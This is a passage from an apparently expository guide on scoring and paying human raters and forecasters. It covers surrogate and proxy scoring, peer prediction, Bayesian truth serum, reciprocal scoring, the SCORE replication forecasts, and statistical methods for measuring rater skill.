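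Delaying a payment weakens the incentive it gives the rater. In the earlier example, reading the trial data improved the expected Brier score by 0.04, which is worth 16 cents at this rate. A rater who values money in July at two-thirds of its value today would value that at about 11 cents today. The organiser can make the delayed part larger, or pay part of a bonus earlier based on a surrogate for the outcome, such as other raters' answers.

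Mixing items with short and long deadlines gives the organiser useful scores sooner. Suppose a rater receives 40 items with a one-month deadline and 40 with a six-month deadline at the start of every month. After three months, the organiser can score 120 short items. If all the items had six-month deadlines, the organiser couldn't score any until the end of the sixth month. Raters also earn regular bonuses on the short items, which may help them trust that the later payments will come. But raters who are good at forecasting the next month may not be good at forecasting events years or decades away.

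Keeping a separate record for each time horizon makes sense, since some horizons may be easier to judge than others. Metaculus similarly awards its medals for long-term questions over longer periods.

Some raters will leave before their items resolve. If they lose their unpaid bonuses, anyone who might leave has less reason to work carefully on items that resolve slowly. The organiser should pay former raters on the same dates as current ones, and tell raters this when they join. If an item uses daily scores, the organiser should stop counting a rater's forecast on the day they leave, because they can no longer update it.

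The organiser should keep former raters in the records. Suppose five raters have an average Brier score of 0.15 and another five average 0.25, so the whole group averages 0.20. If three of the weaker raters leave and the organiser deletes their scores, the average improves to about 0.18 although nobody has become more accurate. Those three raters' labels may still be in the training data, and outcomes that arrive after they leave can help the organiser decide how much weight to give them.

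## Scoring raters before the outcome is known

An organiser who collects drug forecasts in January may want to pay a bonus in March, or choose raters for the next batch, months before the FDA decides. A short test of forecasting skill can help the organiser choose raters, but it doesn't score the forecasts they have already made. To score those early, the organiser needs a surrogate, which is a measure available before the outcome that usually agrees with it, such as an expert panel's vote or the answers of other raters.

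### Correcting for the surrogate's errors

Suppose a panel of outside doctors votes on each drug in March. Let e₀ be the chance that the panel votes for a drug the FDA later rejects, and e₁ the chance that it votes against a drug the FDA later approves. Based on past votes, we estimate that e₀ is 0.1 and e₁ is 0.2.

A rater who gives the drug an 80% chance of FDA approval should expect the panel to vote for it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 66%. If the organiser computes a Brier score against the panel's vote, the rater does best by reporting 66%.

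Liu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, remove this distortion by changing the score. Let S(a, 1) be the score that a report of a would earn if the FDA approved the drug, and S(a, 0) the score if it did not. The corrected score is

[(1 − e₀)S(a, 1) − e₁S(a, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if the panel votes for the drug

[(1 − e₁)S(a, 0) − e₀S(a, 1)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if the panel votes against it

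On average this equals the score the rater would have earned against the real outcome. Suppose the FDA approves the drug. The panel then voted for it with probability 1 − e₁ and against it with probability e₁. Weighting the two numerators by these probabilities gives

(1 − e₁)(1 − e₀)S(a, 1) − (1 − e₁)e₁S(a, 0) + e₁(1 − e₁)S(a, 0) − e₁e₀S(a, 1)

The two terms with S(a, 0) cancel. The other two add up to (1 − e₀ − e₁)S(a, 1), and dividing by 1 − e₀ − e₁ leaves S(a, 1). If the FDA rejects the drug, the same steps lead to S(a, 0).

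A rater who reports an 80% chance of approval gets a true Brier score of 0.04 if the FDA approves the drug and 0.64 if it does not. The corrected score is about −0.13 if the panel votes for the drug and 0.73 if it votes against.

| FDA's decision | Chance of a score of −0.13 | Chance of a score of 0.73 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | 80% | 20% | 0.04 |
| Does not approve | 10% | 90% | 0.64 |

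Because the averages match the true scores, a rater who believes the probability is 80% still does best by reporting 80%. The correction works for any proper score, including the logarithmic one.

The proof assumes that the panel's error rates are the same whatever the rater knows. If a rater has heard that the panel's chair dislikes this type of drug, the panel is more likely than usual to be wrong about it, and the rater can gain by predicting the vote instead of the decision.

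### The extra noise

The corrected score is right only on average. A single score can be −0.13, although a real Brier score is never below zero, and a good forecast gets 0.73 whenever the panel wrongly votes against a drug that is approved.

For any report, the two possible corrected scores are 1/(1 − e₀ − e₁) times as far apart as the two possible Brier scores. In the example, the gap grows from 0.60 to 0.86. The panel's vote is also harder to predict than the FDA's decision. So the organiser needs nearly three times as many items like this one to measure a calibrated rater's average score as precisely as with real outcomes. If both error rates were 0.4, it would take almost 40 times as many. When e₀ and e₁ add up to 1, the vote contains no information about the outcome, and the formula divides by zero.

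### Estimating the error rates

An organiser who has old panel votes and FDA decisions can count the panel's mistakes. If the panel opposed 10 of 50 drugs that the FDA approved, the estimate of e₁ is 20%, give or take about 11 points. The count is only useful if the new drugs resemble the old ones.

Without such a file, the organiser can use other raters' answers as the surrogate. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018), an earlier version of the work, shows how to estimate the error rates from how often raters agree. For each item, the organiser picks another rater at random and treats that rater's answer as z. If the answer is a probability, such as 70%, the organiser sets z to yes with a 70% chance.

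Let π be the share of drugs that the FDA will approve, which nobody knows yet. If raters make their mistakes independently, then

- the share of single answers that are yes is π(1 − e₁) + (1 − π)e₀
- the share of pairs in which both raters say yes is π(1 − e₁)² + (1 − π)e₀²
- the share of trios in which all three say yes is π(1 − e₁)³ + (1 − π)e₀³

The organiser can observe all three shares and solve for the three unknowns. If the shares are 38.0%, 26.2% and 20.5%, then π is 40%, e₁ is 20% and e₀ is 10%. The equations also have a mirror-image solution, in which the FDA approves 60% of the drugs and the raters usually say the opposite of the truth. To rule this out, the organiser has to know whether more or fewer than half of the items will turn out yes.

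Small samples make these estimates unstable. If the share of unanimous trios were 19% and the other two shares stayed the same, the estimated e₁ would rise to 27% and the estimated e₀ would fall to 4%. In a batch of 100 items, that change in the share amounts to one or two items.

The method can detect raters who collude by saying yes to everything. Every share is then 100%, the equations give e₁ = 0 and e₀ = 1, and the organiser knows that the answers are worthless. Copying from a common source is harder to detect. Suppose every rater repeats what the drug company's press release implies, which is yes for 38% of the drugs and no for the rest. All three shares are then 38%, the equations give error rates of zero, and the organiser from then on scores everyone against the press releases.

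Liu and Chen also prove that no method that scores raters using only their answers can make honesty the best policy whatever the other raters say. For any given set of answers from the others, either yes or no earns more, so honesty cannot be best both for a rater who believes yes and for one who believes no. Their own guarantee therefore assumes that each rater follows one policy on all items, such as always telling the truth or always exaggerating.

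### How close surrogate scores come to real ones

Liu and Chen tested the method on seven sets of answers to questions with known answers, and compared the estimated error rates with the real ones. Three of the sets show how much the results varied.

| Questions | True e₁ and e₀ | Estimated e₁ and e₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Prices of artworks | 13% and 61% | 13% and 57% |
| Skin lesions | 29% and 43% | 13% and 29% |
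| General knowledge | 49% and 45% | 35% and 31% |

The estimates for the artworks were very good, even though people were wrong more often than right about one type of answer. For general knowledge, the two true error rates add up to 94%, so the answers were close to random, but the method treated them as fairly informative. It also underestimated both error rates for skin lesions. Shared mistakes would produce this pattern, but Liu and Chen do not test whether they caused it.

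Across the seven sets, a person's surrogate score typically differed from their true average Brier score by about 0.04 to 0.14, depending on the set. A good rater might beat an average one by 0.05, so errors of this size can easily change a ranking.

Surrogate scores may still be good enough to pick out a strong group. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, ranked forecasters in 14 datasets without using any outcomes, then combined only the forecasts of the top tenth or the top ten people, whichever was larger. The result was more accurate than several standard ways of combining everyone's forecasts. The researchers tried five peer-based ranking methods, including surrogate scores, and found no significant difference between them. An organiser who only wants to find a good group can therefore use the simplest of the five.

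### Scoring against the crowd's average

The simplest is probably proxy scoring, which treats the average of the other raters' forecasts as if it were the outcome. If the others average m, a rater who reports r gets (r − m)². Suppose m is right on average, so that it differs from the true probability p only by random error. The expected score is then

(r − p)² + variance of m

and r = p is the best report. Proxy scoring needs no error rates and works even for a single item.

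Proxy scoring fails when the crowd shares a mistake. In the earlier example, nine raters had read a press release and said 80%, while a tenth had read the trial data and said 20%. The tenth rater's proxy score is 0.36, and each of the others gets about 0.004, even if the FDA then rejects the drug. A tenth rater who expects this will report 80%. The rater also has less reason to read the trial data, because reporting what it shows would help the organiser but worsen the rater's score.

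Surrogate scoring has the same weakness, because the surrogate will almost always be one of the nine raters who read the press release.

Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 ways of paying for answers that nobody can check. In one experiment in the review, compared with no reward for accuracy, proxy scoring improved forecasts of unlikely events about as much as the Brier score did. Lehmann also describes "full accuracy scoring", which uses real outcomes for the items that have resolved and proxy scores for the rest. In two forecasting tournaments, this combination predicted people's eventual scores better than their record on resolved items alone. The benefit was greatest early, when few outcomes were available. The proxy scores were much more informative in one tournament than in the other.

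An organiser can mix the two in the same way when paying raters. Suppose a share w of the bonus depends on the proxy score in March and the rest on the true Brier score in July. A rater with belief p who expects the crowd to average m does best by reporting

wm + (1 − w)p

If w is a quarter, the rater who has read the trial data reports 35% instead of 20%. This distortion is much smaller than under proxy scoring alone, but it affects exactly the raters who know something the others don't. An organiser who uses early scores should keep w small, or use them only as feedback to the organiser and not for pay.

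### Peer prediction and lazy agreement

Lehmann uses a picture of an Iberian lynx to show the problem with paying for simple agreement. If a person recognises the species but doubts that others will, they are better off typing just "lynx".

Peer prediction, which economists proposed in 2005, rewards a rater for how well their rating predicts another rater's. Suppose raters check AI answers for factual errors, 20% of the answers contain one, and a careful rater flags 80% of the answers with errors and wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones. If one careful rater flags an answer, there is a 57% chance that another will flag it too. If the first rater finds nothing wrong, the chance that the second will flag it is 14%. The organiser treats each flag as a 57% forecast that the other rater will flag the answer, and each "no error" as a 14% forecast, then computes a Brier score against what the other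 rater did.

If the other rater reports honestly, a rater does best by reporting honestly too. A rater who finds an error can expect a score of 0.25 from flagging it and 0.43 from staying silent. The organiser must know the error rates and the share of faulty answers in advance, and all raters must see the situation in the same way.

The weakness is that raters can do better by not reading anything. Two careful, honest raters average about 0.15. If both say "no error" every time, each gets a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.14², or about 0.02. Neither has a reason to start reading as long as the other doesn't.

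Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment in which people recruited online played a simple version of this game over many rounds. They soon coordinated on false answers that paid more, while people on a fixed wage told the truth more often. Cheating was easy because players could see what each combination of answers would pay. Honesty also took little effort, since players only had to repeat what they had seen, so a fixed wage would probably work less well for tasks that take effort.

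Later versions are harder to exploit. One approach rewards raters for agreeing on the same item and subtracts the rate at which they agree on unrelated items. Two raters who always say "no error" agree just as often on unrelated items, so they earn nothing. The approach does not help with shared errors that vary from item to item, such as those caused by a liking for confident answers.

Peer-based pay can encourage some effort. In another experiment that Lehmann reviews, people had to identify which of two boxes an organiser had chosen, and could do extra unpaid work to draw a marble from that box. They did the most extra work when their pay depended on the true answer, less when it depended on their peers' choices, and the least when it was fixed.

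A payment that encourages honesty may still be a poor measure of skill. In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022) simulated students grading each other's work and also analysed real grading data. Most of the peer prediction schemes they tested measured grading quality poorly compared with simple baselines. The schemes that measured it best were also the easiest to manipulate, though adding a statistical model of how graders behave sometimes improved both measurement and resistance to manipulation. Only a few students grade each piece of work in such a course, and rating projects often have few raters per item too.

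### Bayesian truth serum

The tenth rater in the drug example has a problem because every method so far treats an unpopular answer as a mistake. The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, tries to solve this by asking two questions. Raters give their own answer and predict how many others will give each answer. An answer then earns

ln(actual share / predicted share)

where the predicted share is a type of average, the geometric mean, of everyone's predictions. Raters also earn something for predicting the shares accurately.

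Suppose 70 of 100 raters say the FDA will approve the drug and 30 say it won't, but on average they predicted a 90 to 10 split. "No" scores ln(30/10), or 1.10, and "yes" scores ln(70/90), or −0.25. The reasoning is that raters who have seen the trial data know that most others haven't, so they expect a large majority for "yes". Raters who have seen only the press release also expect a large majority for "yes". If "no" is more common than almost anyone predicted, it probably reflects information that most raters lack.

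The method needs a large group, a short list of possible answers, and raters who started with the same expectations before they learned anything. It can't correct a mistake that everyone makes, because then nobody gives the surprising answer. Raters can also collude, as in peer prediction. The scores can be strange in practice. In a study of energy prices that Lehmann examines, experts who predicted a rise of 11–25% or more than 51% received high scores, while those who predicted 26–50% received negative ones.

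In most experiments on the truth serum, researchers told people that honest answers would earn the most but did not explain the formula, so these experiments do not test the formula itself. Lehmann calls this approach the intimidation method and finds that it works well. In one study, people making a hypothetical choice said they would donate 77% of their earnings, while people who had to pay gave 44%. Others, told that honesty would be rewarded before making the hypothetical choice, said 47%.

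With the lottery payments described earlier, an organiser can truthfully tell raters that honesty gives them the best chance of a reward. With a method in this section, that is true only if the other raters are honest and the method's assumptions hold. An organiser who leaves out those conditions misleads the raters, who may notice after enough rounds.

Lehmann concludes that the evidence for these methods is still too sparse and weak to recommend using them in science, policy or business. Most are also too complicated to explain to the people whose behaviour they are supposed to influence.

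### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method in which the organiser recruits forecasters with good track records, divides them into two teams that cannot communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If forecasters expect the other team to be careful and accurate, their best guess about its median is also their best guess about the truth.

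To compare this with ordinary scoring, the researchers asked people in early June 2021 to forecast ten quantities, such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases, for 30 June. They randomly assigned participants to three groups, and 1,284 people remained after exclusions. One group competed for five $100 prizes for the best Brier-type scores against the real outcomes. Another competed for five $100 prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters from earlier tournaments. In the control group, five people won $100 by lottery.

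The table shows each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the control group's mean. Lower is better.

| Group | People | Error of the central forecast | Error across all five forecasts | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Not scored | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |

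On the main measure, the central forecast, the two scored groups performed almost identically (p = 0.40), and people scored against the superforecasters clearly beat the control group (p = 0.001). The experiment cannot show that the two methods are equally good, because the difference between them has a margin of error of roughly 0.14. Reciprocal scoring could have produced a much smaller improvement than the 0.19 from scoring against outcomes.

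Each person also gave a range for each quantity: the values they thought it had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. Scoring against outcomes was slightly better on a measure that used all five numbers (p = 0.03). But this measure is a poor test of who gave the better range, because it adds up the squared distance of each number from the outcome, so forecasters do best on it by giving the same number five times.

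Lehmann points out a more serious limitation. The participants predicted a separate panel that they had good reason to trust, rather than each other, which makes the experiment closer to a test of proxy scoring. Ordinary raters might behave differently if they had to predict each other.

### Will everyone settle on a lazy answer?

Karger and colleagues illustrate the obvious objection with an example. Three forecasters must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer zero without thinking, find a figure of 100 million with a quick search, or build a serious model and arrive at 500 million. They win a prize only if they all give the same answer. If two of them say zero, the third should say zero as well, and the same applies to 100 million and 500 million, so all three answers are stable.

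Their solution is to assume that at least one forecaster always does the work, that the others know this, and that anyone who does the work reaches the same answer. Under these assumptions, a forecaster who says zero cannot win, which leaves 500 million as the only stable answer.

This argument depends on the all-or-nothing prize. In the version Karger and colleagues recommend, each person's target is the other team's median, and one hard-working member of a team of twelve has little effect on its median, so forecasters would need to believe that about half the other team was working hard. The researchers also suggest safeguards, such as choosing people who care about their reputations, requiring everyone to contribute to team discussions, and having outside judges grade their reasoning. Keeping team membership secret makes it harder for friends on opposite teams to coordinate their answers.

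Private information is another difficulty, because a forecaster who finds an obscure but important article should ignore it unless the other team is likely to find it too. Karger and colleagues calculate that if each member of a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the team will miss it 0.5% of the time. A team of twelve will miss it 28% of the time.

In their second study, in the summer of 2020, two teams of about twelve experienced forecasters estimated how many US deaths from COVID-19 each of 13 policies would prevent. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their true beliefs, and the other seven said they sometimes had not.

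Nobody can check the estimates for policies that the government never adopted, but the forecasters also predicted how many deaths would actually occur. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the real figure was almost 379,000. Their median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, and the real figure for the first nine months was almost 317,000. Close agreement between two careful teams does not rule out a large error that both make.

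### The SCORE programme

The largest field trial of these ideas was part of SCORE, a programme to estimate how reliable findings in the social and behavioural sciences are. DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, started the programme in 2019. Two teams asked people to predict whether claims from 3,000 papers would replicate, meaning that a study with new data would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction.

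Replications are slow and expensive. In *You are invited to join Replication Markets*, Dreber (2019) told potential forecasters that an independent team would choose about 200 of the claims at random for testing. As with the slow judge who checked a random sample of claims, an organiser can score forecasters on the tested claims alone, provided that every claim has the same chance of selection.

However, claims may differ in their chance of selection, and a forecaster may be able to influence that chance. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020), an account by one of the two teams, describes a remedy called a decision market. The organiser divides the payment for each claim by its chance of selection. A claim with a 5% chance pays 20 times the normal amount if someone tests it, and one with a 50% chance pays double. The expected payment is the same for both, so forecasters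 have no reason to concentrate on the claims that are most likely to be tested. Every claim needs some chance of selection, and a chance close to zero makes payments very large and unpredictable.

Forecasters would still have had to wait about a year for the first results, so the Replication Markets team used two kinds of reward. In each monthly round, forecasters first answered surveys on their own, and the team awarded prizes based on their surrogate scores. For the next two weeks, they traded on prediction markets that would pay out when the replications were complete. Liu, Gordon and colleagues report that participation increased after the monthly prizes began, although they had no comparison group.

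Prizes went to the people with the best surrogate scores in each batch of claims. The first round had 300 claims, in 30 batches of about ten. As in any contest for rank, forecasters had a reason to exaggerate their forecasts, and with only about ten noisy scores per batch, luck must have had a large effect on who won.

The prizes also attracted cheating. Charles Twardy, who led the project, wrote in an online comment that in the eighth round the team discovered a coordinated attack that accounted for about a third of the surveys. Left alone, the attack would have changed some forecasts and won the attackers some prizes, but the effect would have been smaller than the team had feared.

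The other team, repliCATS, had small groups follow the IDEA protocol, in which people judge a claim privately, discuss it, and then judge it again. The dataset's description, *repliCATS-SCORE: Elicited human predictions of social and behavioural science replicability*, lists 38 methods the team used to combine the judgements.

### The results from 37 replications

In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, Mody and colleagues (2026) compared both teams' forecasts with 37 independent replications large enough to have a good chance of detecting a real effect.

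| | Replication Markets | repliCATS |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, median and range | 0.76 (0.72–0.82) | 0.76 (0.68–0.81) |
| Correct classifications, median and range | 73% (68–76%) | 68% (59–78%) |

AUC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen claim that replicated had received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen claim that failed to replicate. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect forecaster gets 1. A classification is correct if the forecast was above a cutoff for a claim that replicated, or below it for a claim that failed to.

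The Center for Open Science, which coordinated the replications, gives success rates of 76% and 78% in its press release *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). These match the top of each range in the preprint, and the press release describes them as the results "by best performing metric". It also seems to have switched the teams, assigning 76% to repliCATS and 78% to Replication Markets. The medians are the better guide because, with dozens of ways to combine the forecasts and only 37 outcomes, the best-performing method will look good partly by luck.

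Replication Markets classified 27 of the 37 claims correctly (73%) and repliCATS classified 25 (68%), a difference of only two claims. With so few outcomes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 85% for Replication Markets and from about 51% to 80% for repliCATS. If about half of the 37 claims replicated, the margin of error for an AUC of 0.76 is roughly 0.16 in either direction.

The 37 outcomes are therefore good evidence that people can do better than guessing, especially as Liu, Gordon and colleagues report that prediction markets had correctly classified 73% of 104 earlier replications. But establishing which team's method was better would take hundreds of outcomes. The sample is also too small to test calibration in detail, since a group of ten claims with forecasts around 70% could easily produce either five or nine successes.

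The programme provides even less evidence about surrogate scoring. No group of forecasters did the same surveys without surrogate prizes, so nobody can tell whether the prizes made the forecasts more accurate. Liu, Gordon and colleagues found that survey forecasts weighted by surrogate scores correlated strongly with market prices, but many people took part in both the surveys and the markets and could have made the same mistakes in each.

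The 37 outcomes are also too few to show whether the surrogate scores identified the best forecasters. A rater who judged 300 of the 3,000 claims would on average have had fewer than four of them tested. To find out whether early scores identify good raters, an organiser needs many resolved items for each rater and has to plan for this when choosing the items.

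## Measuring raters' skill and improving it with feedback

Even when raters are honest and the organiser scores them against real outcomes, their scores depend a lot on luck, so an organiser who ranks raters on a few dozen resolved items will often get the order wrong.

### How many items a comparison takes

Suppose each drug in a batch has a 55% chance of approval. Hana gives every drug 60%, and Ivan gives every drug 40%. Hana is closer to the truth, so her expected Brier score is better by 0.15² − 0.05², or 0.02. On any single drug, though, their scores differ by 0.20, in Hana's favor if the FDA approves the drug (0.16 against 0.36) and in Ivan's if it doesn't. Telling them apart is therefore as hard as telling a coin that lands heads 55% of the time from a fair one.

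If δ is the true difference between two raters and σ is the standard deviation of the difference on a single item, the number of shared items needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With δ = 0.02 and σ = 0.2, n is about 780. In the table, σ stays at 0.2 and the true difference varies.

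| True difference in Brier score | Shared items needed | Chance that the better rater leads after 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 125 | 99% |
| 0.02 | 780 | 84% |
| 0.01 | 3,100 | 69% |

An organiser doesn't always need this much certainty. If they must choose between two applicants who cost the same, an 84% chance of picking the better one is well worth having, though it is a poor basis for telling the other applicant that they lack skill.

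The type of question also matters, because a yes/no outcome gives little information about how good a forecast was. The organiser could ask how many new drugs the FDA will approve by 30 June, instead of whether it will approve one particular drug, and have raters give the numbers that the total has a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. A proper score for such answers multiplies the distance between the rater's number and the outcome by a factor that depends on which is larger. If a rater's 95% number is 30, the penalty is 0.95 × 4, or 3.8, if the FDA approves 34 drugs, and 0.05 × 4, or 0.2, if it approves 26.

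In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, 1,147 people answered the same 36 questions in two ways, by naming values for given probabilities (quantile forecasts) and by giving probabilities for ranges of values. Scores for the quantile forecasts were more consistent and became reliable after fewer questions. However, people made more errors with quantile forecasts and seemed to misunderstand them more often, so raters would need some practice first.

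### Items that resolve together

The formula assumes that each item is a separate test. Ten questions about one election are not separate tests, because a rater who expects the Republicans to do well will probably be right about most of them or wrong about most of them. Drug approvals can also be linked, for example if a government shutdown delays every decision past the deadline.

If items come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between two raters' score differences on items in the same group, then n items are worth only

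n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose the 780 items consist of 78 groups of ten, and ρ is 0.3. They are then worth about 210 independent items, and the organiser would need almost 2,900 to get the precision of 780. If everything in a group turns on one event, ρ is 1 and the 780 items are worth 78.

Few organisers will know ρ. They can work without it by averaging each rater's scores within each event and treating each event as one observation when calculating the margin of error. Spreading the items over many unrelated events from the start is better still.

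### Shrinking scores towards the average

Raters with short records fill both the top and the bottom of most rankings, because luck has had little time to even out. The usual correction is shrinkage, which moves each rater's score towards the group's average, and moves it further when the record is short:

estimate = group average + k × (rater's score − group average)

k = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

Here n is the number of items, σ is the standard deviation of the difference between a rater's score on an item and the group's average on that item, and τ is the standard deviation of true skill across raters. Suppose σ is 0.2, τ is 0.03, and the group's average score is 0.20. Then σ²/τ² is about 44.

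| Rater | Items | Average Brier score | k | Estimate after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas | 20 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.175 |
| Kate | 200 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.167 |

Kate is probably a better rater than Jonas, even though his score is better. The organiser should expect Jonas to lose more than two-thirds of his lead over the group on his next items, even if he works just as hard.

The organiser can estimate τ, the spread of true skill, from the scores. Over 100 items, luck alone would give equally skilled raters a spread of 0.2/√100, or 0.02. If the actual spread is 0.036, then τ is √(0.036² − 0.02²), or about 0.03. As another check, the organiser can split the items into two random halves and correlate raters' scores on one half with their scores on the other. That correlation is an estimate of k for a record half as long.

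Shrinkage doesn't correct for raters who skipped the hard items. *Assessing forecast accuracy in the face of varying forecast difficulty* (Bland, 2026) proposes a difficulty adjustment for subjects that are harder to forecast in some periods than in others, so that forecasters who happen to skip a turbulent month gain no advantage.

### Why the top scorer is often not the best rater

Luck is more likely to put a less accurate rater first when hundreds compete than when two are compared. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) simulated tournaments with 100 yes/no questions. In 78% of two-person contests, a forecaster whose probabilities were typically off by 10 percentage points beat one who was typically off by 15. With 300 contestants whose typical errors were spread evenly from 0 to 30 points, the winner was most likely to rank around 100th in true accuracy, and the very best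 forecasters never won.

None of these contestants was gaming the contest. The best forecasters gave nearly the true probabilities, so they got nearly the same score. The weaker ones scattered around the true probabilities, and there were so many of them that a few erred toward the actual outcomes by chance. For example, if every event has a 50% chance, a perfect forecaster's average Brier score is exactly 0.25. Someone who answers 40% or 60% at random averages 0.26, but has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster over 100 questions.

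The result depends on some contestants being almost perfect. When typical errors ranged from 15 to 45 points, better forecasters were more likely to win, although wins were still less concentrated among the best forecasters than one might guess. Aldous also assumed that contestants make independent errors, but real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong together. Even so, an organiser who keeps only the highest scorers from one batch is partly selecting for luck.

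### The Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project, the best-known attempt to find skilled forecasters, took this risk. It was one of several research groups in the IARPA tournament, which started in 2011. Each group recruited its own forecasters, and all the groups asked the same geopolitical questions, with horizons from a few weeks to several months. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) describe in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* how the project picked its superforecasters. After each season, which lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions, the project put the most accurate 2% of forecasters into elite teams for the next season.

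If the first season's ranking had been pure luck, the superforecasters would have fallen back to the average in the second. If skill and luck varied as they do in the example of Jonas and Kate, a group chosen by its scores on 100 questions would keep about 69% of its lead. Aldous quotes the project's researchers, who reported that superforecasters defied regression to the mean two years in a row and stayed highly accurate across hundreds of questions.

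This rules out pure luck, but it doesn't measure how much the ranking reflected skill. Superforecasters worked with other superforecasters after their promotion, which could have improved their forecasts enough to hide the expected decline. Aldous points out that if the selection was less effective than the researchers assumed, the argument that training works is stronger.

A later tournament, IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition (2018 and 2019), provides cleaner evidence. The organisers randomly assigned forecasters to research groups. One group, SAGE, compared people's accuracy on the half of the questions that resolved first with their accuracy on the other half. The two were related in both years, and no one was promoted to an elite team in between.

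### How soon a track record beats a test

SAGE also tested its forecasters before they began, so researchers can use its data to compare the tests with a growing track record. The 2018 forecasters were unpaid volunteers who took a 51-minute battery of reasoning puzzles, questions about thinking style and a quiz on world affairs. The 2019 forecasters were paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk who had to make at least five forecasts in each weekly session and took a battery about a third as long.

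| | 2018, volunteers | 2019, paid workers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 188 | 398 |
| Differences in accuracy explained by tests and background | 14% | 11% |
| Explained with the record on 80 resolved questions added | 57% | 35% |
| Explained with the record on 200 resolved questions added | (too few questions) | 53% |

In both years, past performance was a better predictor than the tests once only 20 questions had resolved. The average paid worker forecast only about one question in seven, so a record on 20 questions might contain three of their forecasts. That gives almost no information about one person's skill, which is why the earlier calculation called for hundreds of items. But across several hundred people, such short records can still predict better than a test that explains 11% of the differences between them.

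Until 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts the volunteers had made predicted their later accuracy better than their past accuracy did. Among the paid workers, whose workload was more uniform, past accuracy was the best predictor from the start. Most raters of AI systems are more like the paid workers.

The figures in the table also depend on a statistical model that adjusts for each question's difficulty and for how long before the outcome a person made the forecast. A simpler measure, which adjusted for difficulty but not for timing, explained 34% instead of 57% in 2018, and 41% instead of 53% after 200 questions in 2019.

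### Other signs of skill

Atanasov and Himmelstein sort more than 40 measures of forecasting skill into five groups, ranked roughly from strongest to weakest. The groups are past accuracy, closeness to other forecasters' answers, behaviour on the platform, psychological tests and expertise. Expertise includes the qualifications and job titles that most organisers rely on when they recruit.

Expert knowledge has some value, but among people who are similarly competent, it can be hard to tell who has more of it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared superforecasters with specialists forecasting in their own fields and found that their accuracy on short-run questions was nearly identical. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the tournament's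 median participant.

Raters' behaviour is useful because the organiser can observe it before any outcomes are known. Forecasters who revise often and in small steps tend to be more accurate than those who make rare, large changes. An organiser can use revision patterns to decide whose work to look at first, but shouldn't pay raters for frequent small revisions, since they can easily move a forecast from 70% to 71% every morning without reading anything.

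*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) reports that the best forecasters were better than others at spotting patterns and reasoning from examples, more open-minded, and better informed about world politics. They also treated forecasting as a skill that takes deliberate practice. These are correlations, so they are more useful for choosing raters than for improving them.

### The Forecasting Proficiency Test

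An organiser recruiting raters for a new project has no track record to judge them by. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* is a one-hour test designed for this situation. It combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions, and its developers report that it explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy about a wide variety of events.

The underlying study gave 1,194 participants a series of surveys. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, describes how the study's preregistered plan separated the predictors from the forecasts they were meant to predict. Answers from the second, fourth and sixth surveys were the predictors, and accuracy in the first and seventh surveys was the outcome. Because the first survey came before the others, part of the analysis used later answers to "predict" forecasts that people had already made. That matters little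 if skill is stable over a month or so, but the study doesn't test whether the result lasts for years.

The paper's abstract doesn't specify whether the 75% refers to observed or latent accuracy. Observed accuracy is the score people actually got on a limited number of questions. Latent accuracy is the score they would get on an unlimited number, which researchers can only estimate with a statistical model. If luck causes a fifth of the differences in observed accuracy, even a perfect measure of skill can explain only 80% of them, and a test that explains 75% of the differences in latent accuracy explains 60% of those in observed accuracy. An earlier version of the test explained a little over 60%, and the increase could come from a better test or from a different way of measuring accuracy.

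The figure for the reasoning tasks alone clearly describes observed scores. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) combined 20 test scores for each of the same 1,194 people and found a correlation of about 0.67 with accuracy, so the tests explained about 45% of the variance. The table shows what each of the three possible figures would mean for a hiring decision, assuming that test results and accuracy are both normally distributed.

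| Variance explained | Correlation | Share of the test's top half who are also in the top half for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.67 | 73% |
| 60% | 0.77 | 78% |
| 75% | 0.87 | 83% |

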